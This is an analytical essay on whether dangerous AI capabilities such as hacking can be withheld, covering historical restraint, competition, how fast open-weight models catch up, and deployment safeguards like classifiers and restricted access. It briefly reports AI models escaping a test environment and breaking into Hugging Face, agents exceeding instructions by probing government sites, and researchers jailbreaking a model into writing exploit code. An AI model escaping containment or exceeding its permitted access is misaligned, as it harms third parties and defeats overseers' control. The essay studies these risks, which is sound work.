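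Geoengineering has the largest gap between cost and benefit. AI Impacts puts the cost of cooling the planet at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. Opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition has prevented the experiments that could show this. The taboo on the subject was strong but depended on a small community. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

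In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. The first such trial for COVID-19 came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts attributes much of this caution to the fact that ethics boards get blamed for approving a harmful trial but usually not for delaying a useful vaccine.

These cases show that norms and regulators can hold back technologies worth a great deal to society, but it is less clear that any single company or government gave up that much. Pfizer, for example, might not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a month or two earlier, because demand wasn't changing quickly. AI Impacts can't tell whether the incentive in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that they are evidence of restraint. It expects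 companies to keep more of the value that AI creates than they could in these cases.

The three cases therefore refute the broad claim that people always pursue valuable technologies, but not the narrower claim that people always pursue a technology that gives its adopters quick and overwhelming gains.

Barnett and colleagues defend the narrower claim against the example of human cloning. They reply that cloning became feasible only about one human generation ago and would take decades or centuries to give a country a competitive advantage. This is plausible, since a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. But if one generation is too short for cloning to count against their view, the evidence on AI can't count for much yet either.

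Renewable energy is a harder case for them. Drago points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments and investors paid to develop solar and wind power before these sources could compete, and both eventually became cheap enough to do so. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on earlier funding decisions.

### When restraint has to be universal

Nuclear weapons are a fairer test of the narrower claim, because they give their owner a large and immediate military advantage. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports that states considered or began about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

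Most governments that considered nuclear weapons did without them, yet nine countries have them. Restraint can keep a capability from spreading widely, but it prevents the capability from existing only if everyone able to build it holds back.

Suppose each group that could build a dangerous capability has a 10 percent chance of deciding to. If five groups decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. With 30 groups, it is 96 percent. Real groups influence one another, so a law or taboo they all respect can lower the total risk a lot, while news of a rival's program can raise it. Restraint is easier while only a few groups have the necessary skill and money.

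The Soviet biological weapons program shows how one group can defeat an agreement. AI Impacts cites it as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. Some AI development would be easy to hide too. An inspector can recognize a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but may not be able to tell a data center training an AI model from one updating a search engine.

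Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been because they forget the weapons that governments didn't build. His examples include a 10-gigaton bomb, radioactive "death dust" and nuclear-powered aircraft. He attributes some of this restraint to a belief that a technology was unworkable or too expensive, some to political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and a few cases to real concern about the risks. But he also finds that AI lacks several features that helped in the past. Some abandoned technologies belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. Others required years of work with no profitable product along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it.

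Competition makes general progress hard to stop, but it doesn't encourage every dangerous capability equally. Companies can sell a model that finds software flaws. A model that covertly persuades voters has a few eager customers, such as political campaigns and hostile governments. A company would earn almost nothing by designing a new human pathogen, and the pathogen could kill the people who released it. For biology, the argument that someone will always aim at a dangerous capability therefore depends on a rare state or group with unusual aims, not on ordinary competition.

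### How competition narrows the choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained in 2015 how technology can seem to follow a fixed path even when people make choices. Organizations and states can turn down a useful technology, but economic and military competition tends to weaken those that do, or pushes them to copy their rivals. Researchers who study one laboratory see disputes and alternatives, as MacKenzie did with missile guidance, while those who compare many countries over a century mostly see the technologies that competition favored.

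On this account, technology is predetermined only to the extent that competition is fierce. This fits well with one of Maas's examples, Japan's Tokugawa government, which restricted firearms for about 250 years while it faced little foreign military pressure.

Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries now favors AI systems that are more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. They think that only global coordination can solve the problem, and that coordination would be easier if people could get most of the benefits of AI from safer systems.

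But competition doesn't always make racing rational. An AI researcher who favors slowing AI down has illustrated this with a simple game. Two rivals each own 10 units of wealth, and each can build a powerful AI system at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has. But if either builds, a disaster occurs with probability *p*, and both lose everything.

If the rival doesn't build, building gains 9 units when all goes well and loses 11 in a disaster, for an average of 9 − 20*p*. That is better than staying out only if *p* is below 45 percent. If the rival does build, staying out loses 10 units whether or not there is a disaster, while building loses an average of 1 + 10*p*. Building is then better unless *p* is above 90 percent.

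| Chance of disaster | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 45% to 90% | Do the same as the rival |
| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the rival does |

The numbers are invented, but in the middle range two rivals would both hold back if they trusted each other and both build if they didn't. Beliefs about the risk also matter, because a government that believes *p* is low will race even if it is wrong. President Trump, for example, thinks fears about AI are overblown.

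In the game, a disaster would ruin the builder too. But most of the harm from hacking or political persuasion would fall on other people, so a builder has less reason to hold back. Laws that make builders pay for the damage could restore some of that reason.

Another AI researcher objects that Barnett and colleagues assume humanity will never get better at acting together. If people build better ways to coordinate, they may later have choices they lack today. This is a fair criticism of a claim about the whole future of civilization, but it is less helpful for capabilities that may arrive within a year or two, before new institutions have time to form.

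### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Recent events are a small test of whether a leading developer can hold back under competition. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as "Critical".

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security standards. It also estimated that the new monitoring, which continues after the pause, uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

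Anthropic did not join in. It had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases but not stopping.

OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. In one case, the agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to pause again. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

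OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a close rival that kept working, so the pauses are evidence that some restraint is possible under competition. But they aren't much evidence about whether a developer would give up a valuable capability, because OpenAI stopped to contain and monitor its models better, not to remove their hacking skill. Astra later completed AISI's hardest simulated attack in every finished run.

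The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by only about 7 percent in two weeks. A developer that held back for longer than its lead over its rivals would provide much stronger evidence, because it would be giving up that lead and not just some time.

### When a delay is worth having

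Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, but deny that they can prevent one that offers overwhelming advantages. Even if they are right, a delay can be valuable. Most people would consider it a success if governments could hold back a dangerous capability for a generation, as they have with human cloning.

Barnett and colleagues reply that delaying full automation would also delay its benefits, which could include medical advances that extend billions of lives. This is a serious objection to slowing AI as a whole, but a much weaker one to delaying a single capability that takes separate, deliberate work to develop, such as covert persuasion.

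How much a delay helps depends on what people do with the time, and on whether they can do it without the dangerous capability. Suppose defenders need six months with a new hacking model to fix the flaws it finds, and attackers get a similar model two months after the defenders do. The attackers have four months when some of the flaws are still unfixed. If a government delays only the attackers by two more months, that period falls to two months. If it delays the model for everyone, the period still lasts four months but starts later, unless defenders can use the extra time to fix flaws with older tools.

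A delay also gives people time to develop substitutes, much as subsidies and research helped develop renewable energy. Scientist AI would need that time, because it is still largely a research proposal, while companies are already selling agents.

A careful developer that pauses alone can make things worse if it stops long enough for a less careful rival to take the lead. It can reduce this risk by keeping the pause shorter than its lead over rivals, or by getting them to accept the same conditions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than pause for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

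## How quickly do dangerous capabilities spread once they exist?

A developer that acts alone in holding back a dangerous capability delays its spread only until rivals catch up. How long that takes depends partly on how fast training gets cheaper and partly on how much the rivals can learn or take from the leader.

### The access and performance effects

Chips do more calculations per dollar every year, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to produce a model of a given quality. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends into a single measure, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on computing power. The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

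When training gets cheaper, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model (the performance effect), so the developers who spend the most reach levels that nobody has reached before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described the same effects for improvements that let models learn from less data.

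Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the best-funded developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. Smaller companies get the same capabilities later, and individuals later still, but by then the leaders have moved further ahead.

If the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls by a factor of *c* each year, and the leader's budget is *R* times the follower's, the follower can afford it ln(*R*) / ln(*c*) years after the leader.

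| Follower's budget as a share of the leader's | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year | Wait if the follower also doubles its budget every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

An actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs about 4.2 years to match the capability the leader had at the start. If the leader has kept spending the same amount, its budget by then buys 100 times as much as it did at the start, so it is still well ahead.

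A threefold yearly fall roughly matches the few examples Pilz and colleagues give. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The cost of the image classifier fell nearly fourfold a year.

The first dangerous biological model might not come from a leading AI company, because a small laboratory could afford to train a specialized one. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

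### Why followers catch up sooner

Open-weight models have recently taken roughly four to seven months to match closed ones. If falling costs were the only way to catch up, and costs fell to a third each year, followers would need between 50 and 70 percent of the leader's budget to catch up that quickly. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and probably have much less than that. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the founder of a security company points out that American companies have the most chips and data.

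Rising budgets explain part of the difference. Leading developers' budgets are rising too, and Pilz and colleagues expect this to widen those developers' lead, since GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. But spending more on the next model doesn't make the previous one harder for others to match.

Followers can also learn from published methods, though leading companies now reveal less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4, so the company's newer ideas reach rivals mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery. Open-weight developers still publish a lot. For example, *GLM-5* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes how to run reinforcement learning more efficiently by separating the generation of new attempts from training on them.

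A third shortcut is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. When a model succeeds at a task too rarely for reinforcement learning to help, training it first on a stronger model's worked solutions can make it succeed often enough. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* mentions distillation as one way for trailing developers to compete. Outsiders usually can't tell how much distillation contributed to a particular model.

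Just knowing that something works can also save a rival a lot of effort. Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who suspected that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on cyberattacks, argued that the really dangerous information was how well such training works, not the model's weights. Rivals could infer that from the announcement. He added that it was hardly surprising, so the announcement may have mattered more as a challenge than as information. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented a later model, GLM-5.3, as an answer to Mythos's restricted access.

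These shortcuts help a company train its own model. Most people will never train one, and they don't need to if someone releases the weights of a capable model. Running that model can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

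### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how quickly capabilities spread by the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. This lag used to be longer; according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4.

Epoch AI found an average lag in general ability of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched two earlier American models, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

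AISI has measured hacking for longer than any other capability. In July 2026, it estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

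| Skill | Measured by | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | Leading models, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
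| Hacking | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of its weights |

An open-weight model can match a closed model released only a few months earlier and still be well behind the best closed one. Using a general index of ability, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But by then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. The same is true of hacking. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, which GPT-6 Astra had already beaten in every finished run.

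### Do dangerous skills spread at a different speed?

Epoch AI measured a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, while CAISI measured a shorter one. They used different tests and mostly different models, and a difference of two or three months is small given how rarely any one company releases a major model. The safest reading is that hacking ability spreads at about the same speed as general ability.

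The lag may depend more on the type of hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a 32-step network attack. AISI considers the longer lag weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and a model may stall on a long attack for reasons unrelated to hacking ability.

The ability to find flaws seems to have spread faster than the ability to exploit them. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, but 54.4 percent on a test of exploiting them, against Mythos 5's 78.0 percent. The near-tie on the first test may be partly an artifact, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have almost reached the highest possible score. Shen (2026), in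 *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 was even further behind at writing exploits in July, scoring 32.2 percent against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

There is very little evidence on how quickly dangerous biology capabilities spread. SaferAI, a research group, put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That suggests the lag in biology is similar to the lag in hacking, but it is one assessment of one model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but this is a difference in propensity to answer, not in ability. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities.

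### Millidge's forecast about Mythos-level hacking

In April 2026, Millidge predicted that open-weight models would probably match Mythos Preview's hacking ability within a year. He thought Anthropic's advantage came less from the size of its model than from its practice environments and worked examples, and that other laboratories and the open-source community could recreate these without enormous computing power.

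The first serious candidate was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on tests of exploiting flaws. This is close to the route Millidge described.

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which had reasons to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous, since it competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own model because it expected such skills to spread. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag supports the claim less clearly. If the lag is measured from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched the best closed models of early 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI also got GLM-5.3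 to build working Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

Kimi K3.1 Pro makes the case much stronger. AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with better defenses than its earlier ones, and found it comparable to Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on one of the three networks, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. That is too few attempts to tell which is better, but enough to show that the two are close. Moonshot released the weights about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Millidge's forecast came true early, at least on this kind of test.

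Millidge's explanation is harder to confirm. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to use the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi K3 came out after Millidge wrote, so K3.1 Pro's results don't show that the open models available in April would have been good enough.

Moonshot also tried to make the model worse at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier adds that Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, perhaps because much of its hacking skill came from general training. Or Moonshot may have removed too little data, or weakened exploit-writing without much affecting the other skills needed for a network attack.

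Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practice on security tasks. Yet the model card calls the skill "emergent" and reports that it developed faster than Z.ai expected. Both accounts can be true if the practice worked better than planned, so the word "emergent" is poor evidence that a skill arose without anyone training for it.

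### Had small models already caught up?

The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, part of the capability had spread before Anthropic restricted its model. Epoch AI points out that such models could in principle matter a lot, because many defenders can search for flaws in parallel.

But Anthropic had already found and publicized those flaws, and recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a small model flags 90 percent of the flawed functions and 5 percent of the sound ones. If someone shows it only the flawed functions, it will look excellent. If it has to search the whole program, it will also produce about 500 false alarms, and an expert will have to check them all. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this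 area probably lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

AISLE also has a commercial interest in the claim. It sells AI-powered security, and Axios reported in June that the company claimed its system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Customers who believe cheap models are good enough have less reason to wait for access to Anthropic's. The claim may still be true, but a convincing test would involve giving small models entire programs with undisclosed flaws and counting the false alarms.

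### Can one developer's refusal last?

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview gave trusted defenders some time to use it before similar models spread, and Fasano and colleagues report that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But by November, anyone could download a model with similar capabilities. A leading developer can choose who gets a hacking model first, but apparently can't prevent others from having one a year later.

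That is evidence about whether many people will have a capability once somebody has built it. It is much weaker evidence that the capability was bound to exist, because the lag starts only when the first developer succeeds. If no leading company had built such a model, Z.ai and Moonshot would have had no proof that the skill was achievable and no rival's result to beat.

A steady lag can arise in two ways. If followers depend on the leader's outputs and example, they will slow down when the leader stops. If they are making the same progress independently a few months later, they will soon overtake a leader that stops. AISI found that the gap held through the large jump in spring 2026, which fits both explanations. To show which is right, a leader would have to stop for longer than its lead, and OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks. Even then, followers might still learn from other leading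 companies that kept going. GPT-5.5 came close to an early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, so rivals would have had an example to follow even if Anthropic had never built its model.

How quickly capabilities reach the wider public also depends on what the companies that catch up with the leading developers choose to do. If training costs fall threefold each year, someone with a hundredth of a leading developer's budget would have to wait about four years to afford to train an equally good model. Such a person could get one after about seven months because Moonshot chose to publish its model's weights. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work, and could have kept them private. If every company able to build such a model kept its weights private, individuals might have to wait years, though the companies could still sell access and spies could still steal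 the weights.

The wait could be even longer for a capability that depends on scarce data. Pilz and colleagues note that cheaper computing power matters less when one actor holds most of the high-quality data in a field. Hacking spread quickly partly because anyone can practice on open-source software. Cheaper training doesn't give developers access to unpublished laboratory results, or to thousands of conversations labeled with how much they changed people's minds.

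## How much does deployment change the case for inevitability?

Deployment decisions have little effect on whether a dangerous capability exists, but they do affect how many people have it and may affect how much harm it does. Moonshot couldn't stop other companies from building hacking models, but it could decide who got access to its own. Anthropic offers one model on two sets of terms, and comparing them shows what the terms change when the capability is the same.

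### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two products use the same underlying model and cost the same. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable, but only organizations that Anthropic has vetted, mainly security teams and life scientists, can use Mythos.

Fable comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of hacking or dangerous biology. When they flag a request, a weaker model answers it, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Anthropic published only Mythos's scores for hacking.

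The substitute model, Opus 4.8, still has some hacking skill. In June, the first model in the Mythos 5 series succeeded in 36.7 percent of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, more than twice Opus 4.8's rate, according to scores that Epoch AI collected. A flagged user therefore loses more than half of this ability, and Opus also has its own safeguards.

An open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro gives its developer much less control:

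| | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Vetted organizations | Anyone who pays | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Requests for help with hacking | Allowed for approved security work | A weaker model answers those that the classifiers flag | Users can train away refusals |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps records for 30 days by default | Same | None by the developer |
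| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No |

Tools and computing budgets matter too. A model that can only write text can advise an attacker, but with network access and permission to run programs, it can attempt the attack itself. A larger budget pays for more attempts. Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 costs a fifth less than Mythos 5, so the same money now buys more than 2.5 times as much use as it did in April.

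When developers deploy a model, they can also limit who uses a skill they never aimed for. When Anthropic launched the Mythos 5 series, it reported that the models were better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Nobody had explicitly trained them for this. The viruses in the test deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic left the skill in the model and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The skill may have been an unavoidable side effect, but most customers couldn't use it.

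### How long did the restriction last?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners on April 7, 2026, through Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software. In a May update, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

That release ended the restriction on the model's general abilities, but Anthropic continued to limit full access to the model's hacking skill. That limit was still in place when Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model, seven months after the restriction began.

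A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but doing so also takes the model away from people who use it for protection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, on June 12, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the approved defenders who used Mythos 5. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back only after the government agreed on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

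### What did Project Glasswing achieve?

The head start was useful only if defenders fixed flaws before attackers could find them. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks what happened to the flaws its models found in open-source software:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
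| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Users are protected from even fewer, because they also have to install the fixes.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck gives a more critical count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every released fix that Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer replied to its report. The broader total rose by 208 over roughly the same two months. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

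Both counts leave out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, which may be where most of the benefit was. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. By late May, business customers had used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Defenders could therefore have done much of this work without exclusive access to the strongest model.

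For open-source software, dealing with reported flaws had become harder than finding them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Many reports also turned out to be less serious than they looked. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) states that Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) states that the lead maintainer of curl examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

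A longer restriction would have given maintainers more time, but many of them mainly needed help checking reports and writing fixes. Waiting is also risky, because other people may find the same flaws. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that others found the flaws first, though some entries may repeat Anthropic's own findings.

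### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for focusing on deployment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of a method, its development into products, and the spread of those products through society. The last stage is slow because people and organizations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to get most of the benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. If AI spreads similarly, the effects of a sudden jump in what models can do will arrive more gradually, and people will have time to influence them.

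Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making the model itself safe, because a marketer and a fraudster could send it the same request for a persuasive email. They would rely more on defenses outside the model, such as email filters, and would let defenders use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

The argument from slow adoption is stronger for some harms than for others. A hospital that wants to use AI has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and connect the model to its records, so a bad product may reach patients slowly. A criminal can start using a new hacking tool the day it becomes available. In security, slow adoption may mainly hold back defenders, who have to test and install fixes across thousands of machines.

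### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

Software security provides an early test of this view. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by November 13, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says AI-assisted searches find most of the flaws now being reported, and that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

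If attackers exploited 1.4 percent of recorded flaws in both years, growth in the total would raise the number exploited from about 670 to about 1,400. However, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows the share falling from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, recorded flaws rose by 45 percent from the previous six months, while exploited flaws rose by 10 percent, to 495.

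Google's researchers found a faster increase using a narrower count. They recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). They think attackers may be using AI to study newly released fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. If so, each fix that comes out of Project Glasswing also gives attackers information they can use.

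The 1.4 percent figure is a poor measure of danger. It is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited in a period, some of them years old, divided by the number newly recorded in that period. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate this ratio, partly because more organizations can now register flaws, which raises the number recorded but not the number exploited. The ratio also counts each exploited flaw equally, whether it affects ten computers or ten million.

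Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 registered flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time, so it can't show whether the project succeeded or was unnecessary.

In the figures so far, finding far more flaws did not immediately cause a proportional rise in attacks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on that point. The figures don't show what happens once attackers have the strongest models, because Garrity's data end in June, when few people outside Anthropic's partner organizations could use Mythos-level hacking skill. Garrity also cautions that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

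The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which is one sign that attacks are already getting faster. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was about 200, the same as in the two previous years.

### When control over deployment fails

Safeguards on a hosted model can fail. The export controls in June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could write the same code, and that the researchers therefore had not reached the skills that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

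Safeguards that block 99 percent of attacks aren't enough if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. Anthropic keeps records of use partly because a person who triggers the classifiers 99 times is easier to notice than one who triggers them once. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. But AISI made progress toward one in a short initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

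Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't add a better classifier, close an account or withdraw the model. One company that publishes its weights can therefore undo much of what more cautious companies achieved by restricting theirs.

Hardware still limits who can run the largest open models. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, as its predecessor did, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte per weight, far more than a home computer has. Many users will rent computing power from a company, which could monitor for misuse if it chose to or if a law required it. A criminal group with its own servers could avoid that monitoring.

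Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by customers, but other risks remain. No customer was involved when OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face in July. Employees could also misuse an internal model, or a foreign government could steal it, and outsiders may not know it exists. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

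### Can restricting use slow development?

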